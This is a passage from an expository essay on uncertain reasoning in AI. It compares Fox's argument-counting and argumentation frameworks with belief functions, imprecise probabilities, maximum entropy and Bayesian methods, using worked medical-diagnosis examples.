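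The broken leg reaches the second class only because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so calling a claim "supported" gives no reason to believe it. A more useful refinement lets the doctor rank the facts. If the man says that the immediate pain is the dominant one, the argument for a gastric ulcer outranks the argument against it, and the gastric ulcer becomes probable.

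Unless someone ranks the facts, the classes depend on the pattern of the arguments and not on their strength, so a weak counter-argument moves a claim from probable to plausible just as a strong one does. The three researchers called their assignment of everyday words to the classes an "interesting experiment" and did not offer it as a theory of what the words mean.

### Belief functions

Belief functions keep the numbers but allow some of the weight to stay uncommitted. Shafer's *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (2013, first presented in 1985) explains them with the example of a man called Fred. We know from experience that 80% of the time Fred truthfully reports what he knows, and the other 20% of the time he says whatever comes into his head. In Wise and Henrion's version, Fred says the streets are not icy. If he is being truthful, they are not icy, but if he is being careless,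 his remark is no evidence either way. So 0.8 of the weight goes to "not icy", 0 to "icy", and 0.2 stays uncommitted between them.

The probabilities here are for a related question, whether Fred is truthful or careless. The belief in a claim is the total probability of the answers that, together with what Fred said, imply the claim. If Fred is careless, what he said implies nothing about the streets, so the probability that he is careless doesn't add to the belief in a claim about them or in its negation.

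A Bayesian who wants to use Fred's 80% needs two more numbers: the prior p that the streets are not icy, and the probability q that a careless remark happens to be right. The posterior is then

P(not icy | Fred's remark) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q))

With p and q both at 0.5, this gives 0.9. On a freezing morning, with p at 0.1, it gives 0.5. Shafer agreed that this is the better argument if there is good evidence for p and q, because it uses more evidence. But if p and q are little more than guesses, he found the belief function more convincing. He thought the evidence for q would often be weak, since we may have no idea how often Fred's idle remarks are true.

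But the belief function is the same on both mornings. Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013) made this kind of objection to Shafer, using two situations that could never share a probability model but produce identical belief functions. She also noted that a belief is not in general a lower bound on a probability. On the freezing morning, for example, Fred's claim is improbable, so hearing it should make us suspect that he is being careless, and the probability that he is truthful falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Shafer replied that a critic without evidence for p and q has no "correct" probability to compare with his answer. His reply holds for a listener who knows nothing about the weather, but not for one who can see frost on the window.

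Shafer's paper also shows how to combine evidence, using a version of the example in which Fred says the streets are slippery. A thermometer reads 31°F, but the speaker knows that ice could not form at that temperature with the day's traffic. The thermometer has a 99% chance of working, regardless of what Fred is doing.

| Fred | Thermometer | Probability at first | Probability after the conflict | What follows |
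|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Working | 0.792 | 0 | A contradiction |
| Truthful | Broken | 0.008 | 0.04 | Slippery |
| Careless | Working | 0.198 | 0.95 | Not slippery |
| Careless | Broken | 0.002 | 0.01 | Nothing |

Fred and the thermometer can't both be right, so we delete the first row and divide the others by their sum, 0.208. This gives a belief of 0.04 that the streets are slippery and 0.95 that they are not, while 0.01 is committed to neither. This procedure, called Dempster's rule, requires independent evidence, as multiplying likelihood ratios does. If Fred instead usually notices when the thermometer is broken, and then has a 90% chance of being careless, the belief that the streets are slippery drops to 0.005.

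*Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) reports that critics have rejected belief functions mainly because they consider Dempster's rule arbitrary, but also because the beliefs lack a suitable interpretation as bets. The paper defends them for use in court, where a judge can start with no belief in either guilt or innocence and will not convict until there is enough evidence. Belief functions can also require more numbers than probabilities do. To choose between four exclusive diagnoses, a probabilist needs three numbers, but a belief function can assign weight to any of the 15 non-empty sets of diagnoses, which takes up to 14.

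### Sets of probabilities

Another approach, imprecise probability, replaces the single number with a set of probabilities. The agent in the betting example who would buy a ticket on rain at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6 is committed only to a probability somewhere between the two. When evidence arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the set. If the doctor can say only that the prior for an ulcer lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and pain has a likelihood ratio of 4, the posterior lies between 0.04 and 0.31.

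A very wide range of prior probabilities makes learning impossible. If the prior for "not icy" can be anything from 0 to 1, then so can the posterior after Fred has spoken, however reliable he is. Belief functions avoid this by leaving the prior out, which is also why the frost doesn't affect their result.

Dilation is a stranger problem. New information can widen the range of probabilities whatever that information turns out to be. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, so the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. You know nothing about whether a street in a distant city is icy, so you let the probability of ice, e, range from 0 to 1. The coin and the ice are unrelated. A friend who has seen both agrees to tell you only whether they match, meaning either heads and ice or tails and no ice.

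- Heads and ice has probability 0.5e.
- Tails and no ice has probability 0.5(1 − e).
- A match therefore has probability 0.5, whatever e is.

If the friend reports a match, the probability of heads is 0.5e/0.5 = e. If the friend reports a mismatch, it is 1 − e. Either way, your probability for heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1, and you knew beforehand that this would happen.

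This can affect decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin shows heads. An agent that judges a bet by the worst probability in its set would buy the ticket before hearing from the friend and refuse it afterwards, so the agent would pay not to hear from the friend. A Bayesian who sets e to 0.5 avoids this problem, because the probability of heads stays at 0.5. Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that the widening is appropriate, since the friend has linked a coin you understood to a street you don't understand. Dilation makes sets of probabilities awkward for a program that has to act on what it learns, though it is not a contradiction.

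### Two dice that start at one sixth

Cheeseman replied to all such schemes that a single probability does not have to represent everything a reasoner knows. Suppose you know that one die is fair and another is loaded, but you don't know towards which face. The probability of a six on the next throw is 1/6 for both. Critics said that using 1/6 for the loaded die implies more knowledge than we have. Cheeseman answered that 1/6 correctly describes our current knowledge, which we expect further throws to change, whereas we will learn nothing from further throws of the fair die.

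To see how the loaded die changes our belief, we need a prior over its six unknown chances. A uniform prior treats every set of six chances that add up to 1 as equally credible. After k sixes in n throws, Bayes' rule then gives

P(next throw is a six) = (k + 1) / (n + 6)

as if we had already seen each face once before we started. With no throws this is 1/6, and after ten sixes in a row it is 11/16, or about 0.69. Another reasonable prior supposes that one face, equally likely to be any of the six, comes up half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time.

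| | Before any throw | After one six | After ten sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Loaded die, uniform prior | 1/6 | 2/7 | 11/16 |
| Loaded die, one favoured face | 1/6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The first row assumes complete certainty that the die is fair, which nobody has. The probability of ten sixes in a row is about 1 in 60 million if the die is fair, and 1 in 3,003 if it is loaded, with a uniform prior over how. Someone who initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the die was loaded in this way would, after seeing ten sixes, be about 95% sure of it and put the probability of a six on the next roll at about 0.66.

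Cheeseman accepted that one number is sometimes too few. His example is a black box that prints decimal digits. Before seeing any, we give a 7 a probability of 0.1. After 10,000 digits in no noticeable order, 1,000 of each, we still say 0.1, but we no longer expect further digits to change our minds. The standard deviation of our uncertainty about the probability itself has shrunk to about 0.003. If we must decide now, the single number is enough, because under decision theory the average leads to the same action as the whole distribution. If we can wait for more evidence, we also need the spread to judge whether waiting is worthwhile.

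Cheeseman's reply therefore replaces the single number with a distribution over possible chances, which is still a probability distribution. Its weakness is the choice of distribution. The last two rows of the table both describe a die loaded in an unknown way, yet they give different answers after ten sixes. Cheeseman's example of a ship somewhere in the Atlantic raises the same difficulty. If equal areas of sea are equally probable, the ship is more likely to be at an equatorial latitude than at a polar one. If equal bands of latitude are equally probable, it is less likely to be in any given square mile near the equator than in one near the poles. No prior is neutral about both area and latitude, and Cheeseman concluded that there is "no substitute for a careful analysis of each problem".

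### Chance and ignorance in machine learning

Cheeseman's two dice illustrate the difference between uncertainty from chance, which machine-learning researchers call aleatoric (after the Latin for dice), and uncertainty from ignorance, which they call epistemic. Researchers have debated this distinction intensely in 2025 and 2026. A doctor's program might refer a patient to a specialist when its uncertainty comes from ignorance, but not when it comes from chance.

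The usual way to separate them starts with several models that fit the data and uses entropy, which measures unpredictability and is 1 bit for a fair coin:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between the models

The first term on the right is supposed to measure chance, and the second ignorance. A fair coin scores 1 for chance and 0 for ignorance. A trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails scores 0 and 1. Both coins have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss.

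Researchers disagree even about the trick coin. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out that ignorance is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining models disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many models remain, since there are only two. The article also reports an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve estimation methods, in which the scores for chance and for ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. In practice, the two scores put cases in almost the same order.

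Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual entropy measure of ignorance conflicts with the usual definition of ignorance as uncertainty that more data would remove. A medical example illustrates the proof. At hospital A, each test result is a fair coin toss. At hospital B, every patient gets the same result, but nobody knows whether it is positive or negative. A program has records only from A and must predict a result at B. By the entropy measure, its uncertainty is entirely ignorance. More records from A would not reduce that uncertainty, but one patient's result from B would remove it. Young therefore divides ignorance into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that needs data from another source.

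The labels also depend on the model. A coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's initial motion well enough to predict how it will land (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). A doctor who can still ask a patient about pain can call her uncertainty ignorance, but if she must decide without asking, it might as well be chance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman show in *Position* (2025) that a model's systematic errors make current methods overestimate chance and underestimate ignorance. For example, if someone fits a straight line to curved data, these methods can count the line's misfit as noise.

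Other researchers want to keep the distinction between chance and ignorance and improve the measurements. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 datasets from real inputs and artificial outcomes so that they could calculate the correct amount of each. They tested 17 methods and found that most tracked the spread of plausible answers better than the full expected error, because the methods missed the predictor's own bias. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two labels cannot cover all the quantities researchers want. They start from a decision and define uncertainty as the loss a reasoner expects from its best action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error and the entropy if the loss is logarithmic.

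Everyone in this debate uses probabilities. They disagree about which summaries of a probabilistic model should get which names, so the debate supports Fox's view that there are several kinds of uncertainty but gives no reason to abandon probability.

### Extension or redescription

A probabilist can translate most of Fox's labels too. A possible claim has a probability above zero. An argument from general knowledge helps to set the prior, and an item of evidence is a finding with a likelihood ratio above 1. On this reading, the labels "plausible" and "probable" separate the prior from the likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule multiplies together. But a Bayesian program can store its priors and likelihood ratios separately, so where a good probabilistic model exists, Fox's first argument mostly redescribes it.

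The translation requires a complete model, which Fox's labels don't need. Suppose that halfway through the consultation the doctor thinks of an overactive thyroid. Fox's program can add it as possible without giving it a number or changing any other label. A probabilist has to take probability away from the explanations already on the list, unless she had set some aside for causes she hadn't thought of. The six classes can also grade claims when the database contradicts itself, whereas no probability distribution can make all the statements in such a database certain. Here the first argument does extend probability, but it provides less guidance, since "possible" and "plausible" don't tell the doctor which treatment to choose.

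Belief functions lie between these cases. Shafer and Laskey disagreed about the value of these functions but described them in similar terms, as incomplete probability models.

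## What can be done when the probabilities are unknown?

Belief functions let a reasoner leave some weight uncommitted, but the reasoner still needs a figure for how often Fred tells the truth. Fox's second argument concerns problems for which nobody has such figures. It distinguishes strong methods, which give precise answers under demanding assumptions, from weak methods, which assume little but give less precise answers. For the patient who has lost weight, a full probability model is a strong method because it gives the exact probability of an ulcer if its priors, likelihood ratios and independence assumptions are right. Counting the reasons for and against an ulcer is a weak method, which can show at most that an ulcer has more in its favour than dieting.

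Fox took an example of weak knowledge from his employer, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, whose public relations policy reflected the rule that it is unwise to claim a breakthrough in cancer. The rule is useful although nobody has defined "breakthrough". Fox thought that any definition precise enough for a formal model would make the rule's meaning unrealistically narrow.

### Ill-defined problems

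A problem is ill-defined when the reasoner lacks something that a strong method requires, or can't tell whether the method's assumptions hold. The most familiar case is missing numbers. Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, explain that a full set of symptom frequencies can take years to collect because researchers must wait for rare conditions to turn up. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 of a clinic's patients, and we want to know to within about ten percentage points how often it causes pain after meals. We need about 100 patients with the disease, so the clinic must see about 100,000 people. The resulting figures may still be wrong for a clinic with different patients.

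Other gaps are harder to fill. Lindley admitted that he had no scientific advice on how to list the possible actions, and in 2003 Fox cited this to argue that doctors may lack much more than numbers.

| What is missing | The patient who has lost weight |
|---|---|
| A number | How much more common pain after meals is with an ulcer than without one |
| A hypothesis | Nobody has thought of an overactive thyroid |
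| A relevant finding | Nobody has realised that her appetite matters |
| An option | Nobody has considered treating her before the diagnosis is settled |
| The decision itself | Whether to diagnose her now, judge only how urgent the case is, or refer her to a colleague |

In 1985 Fox saw two ways to handle an awkward problem, which were to elaborate the model until it covers the details or to use a method that is less sensitive to them. He thought the computer scientist Paul Cohen had done the first with his theory of endorsements, in which a program judges each hypothesis by its recorded reasons for believing or doubting it. Fox preferred the second because, quoting Cohen's own book, he thought a method like Cohen's risks being "too cumbersome to be useful".

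### When counting agrees with Bayes' rule

The simplest such method is to count reasons, which ranks claims even if nobody knows how strong any argument is. Fox justifies this with a principle he credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes, that someone with no reason to be more confident in one competing hypothesis than another may be equally confident in each. Fox extends the principle from hypotheses to arguments. Psychologists call the method tallying, and Buckmann and Şimşek (2016) report that it can rival statistical learning methods.

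We can work out when counting must give the same order as Bayes' rule. Suppose that f findings favour a hypothesis and a findings count against it, and that:

1. all the hypotheses under comparison have the same prior;
2. the findings are conditionally independent;
3. every favourable finding has the same likelihood ratio λ, and every unfavourable one has the ratio 1/λ.

Multiplying the ratios then gives

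posterior odds = prior odds × λ^(f − a)

Since λ is greater than 1, a larger value of f − a always means a more probable hypothesis, so the doctor can rank the hypotheses without knowing λ. This is the best case for Fox's argument.

The result supports subtracting the number of arguments against from the number for. Fox's programs don't do this. One of them, the prescribing system CAPSULE, ranks drugs by the ratio of arguments for to arguments against. In diagnosis, ranking by this ratio can give the wrong order. Suppose diagnosis A has three arguments for and one against, while B has six for and three against. The ratios are 3 and 2, so A ranks first. But if all three conditions hold and λ is 2, even prior odds become 4 to 1 for A and 8 to 1 for B.

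### How counting goes wrong

Priors cause the largest errors. Suppose three findings each have a likelihood ratio of 5, no finding counts against the disease, and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The posterior odds are then 125 to 1,000, a probability of about 11%.

| Findings in favour | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 to 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 125 to 1,000 | 11% |
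| 4 | 625 to 1,000 | 38% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 1,000 | 76% |

A common complaint with prior odds of 1 to 4 and one finding of the same strength has a probability of 56%. Counting arguments puts the rare disease first, by three to one. In an example from Fenton and Neil (2010), a test leads doctors to diagnose a disease in 51 of 1,000 people, but only one of them has it. Each of the 51 has one argument for the disease and perhaps none against it. Fox and Krause themselves cite a comparison in gynaecology in which a qualitative method and a probabilistic one gave different results only when the diagnosis was rare.

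A defender of counting could treat rarity as an argument against the disease, as Fox does with the 20-year-old patient. But rarity would have to count as about four arguments here, because it takes more than four findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, to cancel prior odds of 1 to 1,000. Fox allows for this by letting a designer give arguments whole-number weights and add them up. If the weights are proportional to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, adding them is Bayes' rule with rounded numbers.

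Counting also fails when the findings differ in strength. Two findings for a hypothesis, each with a ratio of 2, multiply its odds by 4, but a single finding against it with a ratio of 10 outweighs them.

Dependent findings cause errors in both directions. A doctor's letter that repeats a laboratory result is not a second argument, and neither is the sister's report of the patient's pain. If the laboratory test has a likelihood ratio of 5 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, counting the result once raises the probability to 36%, but counting it twice raises it to 74%.

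Findings can also be stronger evidence together than separately. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* illustrates this with a puzzle. Someone hands you one of three urns, each equally probable, and you draw balls from it, putting each ball back. Urn 1 contains black and white balls in equal numbers, urn 2 only white and urn 3 only black. You draw a white ball and then a black one. Either draw alone would leave the probability of urn 1 at one third, but together they make it certain that you have urn 1.

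| | White ball | Black ball | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Urn 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Urn 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither the white ball nor the black ball, taken alone, changes the probability of urn 1, which stays at 1/3. A program that counts only favourable arguments therefore finds one for urn 2, one for urn 3 and none for urn 1, even though urn 1 is certainly the right answer. Fox's label "possible" solves this problem, because the white ball makes urn 3 impossible and the black ball makes urn 2 impossible. A program should therefore eliminate the impossible hypotheses before counting arguments.

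### Filling in the missing numbers

Cheeseman accepted that the known probabilities are usually far from enough to determine the ones a reasoner needs. He proposed using maximum entropy, which means choosing, from the probability distributions that fit what is known, the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose two symptoms each occur in 60% of patients, and nobody has recorded how often they occur together.

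| Patients with both symptoms | Probabilities of both, only the first, only the second, neither | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60, 0, 0, 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| 36% | 0.36, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 | 1.94 bits |
| 20% | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0 | 1.52 bits |

The symptoms are independent in the middle row, which has the greatest entropy of all the possible cases. Any other choice assumes a link between the symptoms that nobody has observed, so Cheeseman called maximum entropy the value of "least commitment". In his view, conditional independence is the only consistent assumption for someone who knows nothing about how findings interact.

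He also gave a reason to prefer a definite guess to none. If maximum entropy predicts that 36 patients in 100 will have both symptoms but 55 do, the doctor has discovered a link between them. She should keep the method and add the new information. Someone who only counts reasons has no such prediction to compare with the 55 patients.

But the results of maximum entropy depend heavily on what information the programmer has supplied. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, notes that being neutral about each of many hypotheses can imply a strong belief about their combination. Someone who gives each of many coin tosses an even chance of heads must be almost certain that at least one will land heads. Similarly, if a program is given only the names of ten diseases, maximum entropy assigns equal probability to all 1,024 combinations. Each disease then has a probability of 0.5, the average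 patient is expected to have five of them, and the probability that a new patient has at least one is 99.9%. Cheeseman would answer that everyone knows most people don't have most diseases, and that having only a poor estimate of a prior doesn't justify leaving it out.

Maximum entropy also makes little use of the kind of knowledge that Fox cares about. Suppose a doctor knows that pain after meals makes an ulcer more likely but has no idea by how much. The distribution with the greatest entropy makes the pain as nearly independent of the ulcer as her knowledge allows. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1, or as close to 1 as she permits, and the pain has almost no effect on the probability of an ulcer.

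She can do better by treating the unknown frequencies as Cheeseman treated the loaded die, with a distribution over their possible values. Let p be the frequency of pain among patients with an ulcer and q the frequency among the others. She knows only that p is greater than q, and she treats every such pair as equally credible. The average value of p is then 2/3 and the average value of q is 1/3, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If she is equally ignorant about every finding, and learning the frequencies for one would tell her nothing about another, each favourable finding doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them:

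posterior odds = prior odds × 2^(f − a)

Under Bayes' rule, then, someone who knows only the direction of each finding should subtract the arguments against from the arguments for. Fox's extension of Keynes's principle to arguments holds up well here, and a probabilist can accept it. The probabilist's version has the advantage of keeping the prior in the formula. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, three such findings leave a probability of about 0.8%, so the doctor can see that she should look for something else.

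### The best of several improbable options

Cheeseman's other reply was that a ranking can't show whether the best option is improbable. Suppose exactly one of three explanations is true, and all three start out equally probable. The first has two findings in its favour, and the other two have one each. Each finding multiplies the odds of the explanation it favours against each of the others by λ.

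| λ | Leading explanation | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The count is the same in every row, but in the first row the leading explanation is more likely to be wrong than right. If a treatment does 10 units of good when that explanation is true and 10 units of harm when it is false, its expected value is −2 in the first row and about +8 in the last. Cheeseman granted that a ranking is enough for someone who has to pick one of the options. But a doctor can usually decline them all, by waiting or ordering another test, and so needs more than a ranking.

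Fox and Krause agreed that a doctor should not act just because one option has the highest score, and they suggested further conditions, such as waiting until no further finding could change the order, or accepting a diagnosis only if it explains all the symptoms. These conditions guard against a chance run of early findings, but they don't resolve Cheeseman's objection, because a very rare disease can explain every symptom and still be improbable. Their suggestion to look for an action that is right whichever explanation is true works better, because the missing probabilities then don't matter. For example, a doctor who can't tell a gastric ulcer from a duodenal one may not need to, because drugs that reduce stomach acid treat both. For other cases, Fox and Krause had no general rule for when arguments should persuade, and they described the question as poorly understood.

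### Whether the numbers are worth their cost

Fox answered these objections on practical grounds. In 2003 he granted that standard probabilistic methods could be built into his medical systems, but argued that estimating the numbers takes effort that any improvement in the decisions might not justify. He has a point about carefully measured frequencies, as the clinic with 100,000 patients shows. But a doctor can guess with almost no effort that a disease affects between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000 people, and that guess alone prevents the worst errors of counting.

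Rough probabilities may well be good enough. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested this on three Bayesian networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. They multiplied the odds of the networks' probabilities by random factors and ran simulated patients through the altered networks. Even at the mildest setting, the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of up to ten, which can turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. The average probability that the networks gave to the true diagnosis fell only modestly, though it dropped sharply when errors in the priors became extreme. Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and links matters much more than putting precise numbers on them.

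Their measure makes noisy networks look better than they are, as their own example shows. Suppose patients with certain findings have a disease 70% of the time. One system always reports 0.7, and another reports 1 or 0.4 at random, each half the time. Both give the truth an average probability of 0.58, so the measure scores them equally. The squared penalty that de Finetti and Lindley used, applied only to the belief that the disease is present, averages 0.21 for the steady system and 0.30 for the erratic one. A doctor would also notice the difference, because the erratic system is sometimes certain and wrong. The simulated patients came from the same knowledge base as the networks. The errors were also random, whereas an expert who consistently overrates rare diseases could do more harm.

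Even so, the result weakens Fox's case against using numbers as much as it supports his case against precision. If large random errors do little damage, a designer can use an expert's rough guesses instead of waiting years for statistics. Where an expert will say only that a finding counts for or against a disease, the designer can give every finding the same ratio and guess the priors. Simply counting the findings for and against is then mainly useful for ranking options that are about equally common and have findings of similar strength.

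### When the structure is missing

Missing hypotheses are a different problem, because nobody can estimate a probability for something they have not thought of. The Bayesian agent in *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* starts with a set of hypotheses and a set of possible observations, and its probabilities cover only those. Bayes' rule can update those probabilities but can't add new hypotheses or possible observations.

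Cheeseman discussed a related puzzle in which five unknown "concepts", a to e, each have a probability of 1/5. We then learn that a is two concepts, f and g, so each of the six concepts now gets 1/6. The probability of b has fallen although we have learned nothing about b. Cheeseman replied that this happens only because the concepts are meaningless, and that no theory can give useful results for an undefined problem. According to Peden, Keynes had dealt with the same difficulty by allowing equal probabilities only for alternatives that nobody can divide into others of the same kind. Doctors seldom have a list of such alternatives. They can divide "ulcer" into gastric and duodenal, and "dieting" by its motive. The method of counting arguments has the same weakness, since pain after lunch and pain after dinner could be one argument or two.

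Fox and Krause tried to show how a program could extend its own list of possibilities. They imagine a young man, Fred Smith, with stomach pain after meals and weight loss. The program's medical knowledge suggests a gastric ulcer or stomach cancer. His youth counts against both, but according to the same knowledge, duodenal ulcers are more common in young people, so the program adds one to the list. His normal appetite then counts against cancer. An examination of his stomach shows nothing wrong, and the program recommends antacids for the symptoms.

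Counting contributed very little to this result. The program found the new hypothesis by drawing logical consequences from general medical knowledge. If that knowledge had not included duodenal ulcers, the program would have missed them just as a Bayesian network would. Cheeseman had already said that practical reasoning needs logic to find the possibilities, so he could accept all of this. Fox's argument therefore shows that a reasoner needs more than probability to set up a problem, but not that it should weigh the hypotheses by some other means once it has them.

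Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) analysed how expert physicians handled a risky decision, looking separately at how the physicians broke the problem into manageable steps and how they represented likelihoods.

In *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a paper from the late 1980s, D'Ambrosio (2013) complained that research on uncertainty had neglected the first task, and built a program that uses logic for it and probability for the second. He tested it on Henrion's story of the Chernobyl reports. One radio report gives a belief of 0.7 that thousands have died. When a newspaper report arrives, the program checks whether the two share a source. It concludes that they probably don't, records their independence as an assumption, and raises the belief to 0.91, which is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3. It then continues to check for evidence against the assumption. When it finds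 that both reports came from the same source, it withdraws the assumption, redraws the links between the reports and the deaths, and returns the belief to 0.7.

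## Can a system choose between methods of handling uncertainty?

D'Ambrosio's program could withdraw an assumption about its evidence, but it always weighed its hypotheses by probability. Fox argued, third, that a system should also be able to choose how to weigh its hypotheses, using stored descriptions of several uncertainty calculi. He saw knowledge about uncertainty as specialised but applicable in every field, so he thought a program could reason about it too.

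His 1985 paper only sketches the idea. It has four rules for revising a belief when new information arrives, but none for deciding when to use Bayes' rule and when to use belief functions.

### Four rules for revising a belief

| Rule | What the program does | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | It leaves a belief alone if the new information has no bearing on it | The patient's youth counts against an ulcer, but an ulcer is still possible |
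| Inconsistency | If a conclusive argument meets compelling evidence against it, the program reports the conflict or checks the sources | A scan shows a stomach ulcer, but her file records that surgeons removed her stomach |
| Precedence | It lets a conclusive finding override a probable one, and a probable one override an assumption | Her file lists no drugs, so the program assumes she takes none, until a pharmacist reports selling her aspirin |
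| Aggregation | It weighs inconclusive reasons for and against | Pain after meals suggests an ulcer, and her age counts against one |

Only aggregation needs a calculus. The other rules determine whether to combine the evidence, and Bayes' rule already covers two of them. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, and one with a very large ratio outweighs the other evidence.

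Inconsistency is different because a probabilist must first model how scans and files can be wrong, as with Alice's and Bob's reports, whereas Fox's rule needs only the conflict itself. Fox had found no contradiction in the scheme as a whole but could not rule one out, and he wrote that "heuristics carry no guarantees".

### An agent that sets up its own decisions

By 2003 Fox had a broader reason for wanting flexible systems, which he called the cognitive argument. In statistical decision theory, a human analyst lists the options and the relevant evidence before calculation starts. A robot or program working alone has no analyst, so it must work out for itself whether to diagnose the patient who has lost weight, treat her at once or refer her to a colleague.

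Such an agent must also examine its own reasons, so Fox wanted arguments to be explicit objects that a program can inspect and question. A Bayesian program can inspect and question its stored likelihood ratios in much the same way, but probability doesn't specify which questions the program must decide.

Fox also distinguished arguments, which are easy to revise, from commitments, which an agent may refuse to give up. He thought refusal could be understandable, because admitting an error might expose the agent to liability or charges of incompetence. These concerns might stop a person from admitting a mistake, but they would be a bad reason for a medical program to keep a diagnosis of an ulcer.

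In the late 1980s Paul Cohen, whose theory of endorsements Fox had found too cumbersome, made the related complaint that researchers on uncertainty were preoccupied with updating degrees of belief, mostly in medical diagnosis (Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*). He thought the best AI programs treated the calculus as a detail and coped with uncertainty by choosing carefully what to do next. His group's program MUM, for example, planned a sequence of medical tests to learn the most at the least cost. A probabilist can also calculate the value of a test, from how often its result would change the treatment. But if Cohen was right, the order of the tests matters more than the calculus, and the ability to switch between calculi is worth less than Fox's third argument suggests.

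### A logic with interchangeable signs

The machinery for switching came in 1993. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, first presented that year, separated the building of arguments from the weighing of them. Each argument has three parts:

- a claim;
- its grounds, which are the facts and rules that lead to the claim;
- a sign, which shows how strongly the argument supports the claim.

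The signs come from a "dictionary", which the designer can replace without changing how the program builds arguments. The simplest dictionary has only "+", for support. Another adds "++", for conclusive support, and a third uses numbers from 0 to 1. A separate function then combines the signs of all the arguments for a claim. One way to do this without numbers is to sort claims into the six classes from "open" to "certain".

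In Fox and colleagues' example, a program knows four things about cells:

1. Cells normally limit their own growth (+).
2. Tumour cells are cells (++).
3. Tumour cells do not limit their growth (++).
4. This is a tumour cell (++).

The program combines statements 4, 2 and 1 into an argument that this cell limits its growth. An argument takes the sign of its weakest step, so this one has the sign "+". The program also combines statements 4 and 3 into a conclusive argument that the cell does not limit its growth. The aggregation function returns "++" if any argument for a claim is conclusive, and otherwise returns the number of arguments for it. The program therefore returns 1 for "limits its growth" and "++" for "does not".

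So far the program has weighed each claim separately from its opposite. A further rule lets a conclusive argument against a claim defeat the arguments for it. If the program counts only undefeated arguments, "limits its growth" drops to 0. For Tweety the penguin, someone had to add the principle that the more specific rule wins, but here the signs already distinguish the rule with exceptions from the rule without them.

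### Two arguments for cancer

The next example uses numbers. An elderly patient has lost weight, and there are two arguments that she has cancer, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5. Fox and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and treated the symptoms as independent. They combined the arguments by a rule from Jacob Bernoulli's book of 1713:

0.7 + 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85

If 0.7 is the chance that one argument holds and 0.5 the chance that the other does, both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so at least one holds with probability 0.85. MYCIN used the same formula to combine two favourable rules. Counting the arguments would give 2, and taking the strongest would give 0.7.

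These results are on different scales, but each method can still rank the possible explanations. Suppose there is also one argument of 0.8 for an overactive thyroid and three arguments of 0.3 for depression.

| Explanation | Strengths of its arguments | Count | Strongest | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.7, 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | **0.85** |
| Overactive thyroid | 0.8 | 1 | **0.8** | 0.80 |
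| Depression | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | **3** | 0.3 | 0.66 |

Each method ranks a different explanation first. Fox described Bayes' rule as one more aggregation function, but it needs a prior probability, which the others ignore. Suppose that two findings are conditionally independent and that the probability of cancer is 0.7 given the first alone and 0.5 given the second alone. With a prior of 0.1, the likelihood ratios are 21 and 9, and the two findings together give a probability of 0.95. With a prior of 0.5, the second finding is no evidence, and the combined probability is 0.7.

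Fox and colleagues listed conditions that a sensible aggregation function should meet. For example, another argument for a claim must never lower confidence in it, and a conclusive argument must outweigh all the inconclusive ones. Counting arguments, taking the strongest one and applying Bernoulli's rule all meet these two conditions, so a program can't use the conditions to decide which diagnosis to prefer.

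### A bird that may not be a bird

A program from 2026 shows that the choice matters even when everyone uses numbers between 0 and 1. Tammet (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, describes GK, which proves statements from facts and rules that can carry confidence values and exceptions. One of the test cases has three items:

- "a is a bird", with confidence 0.5;
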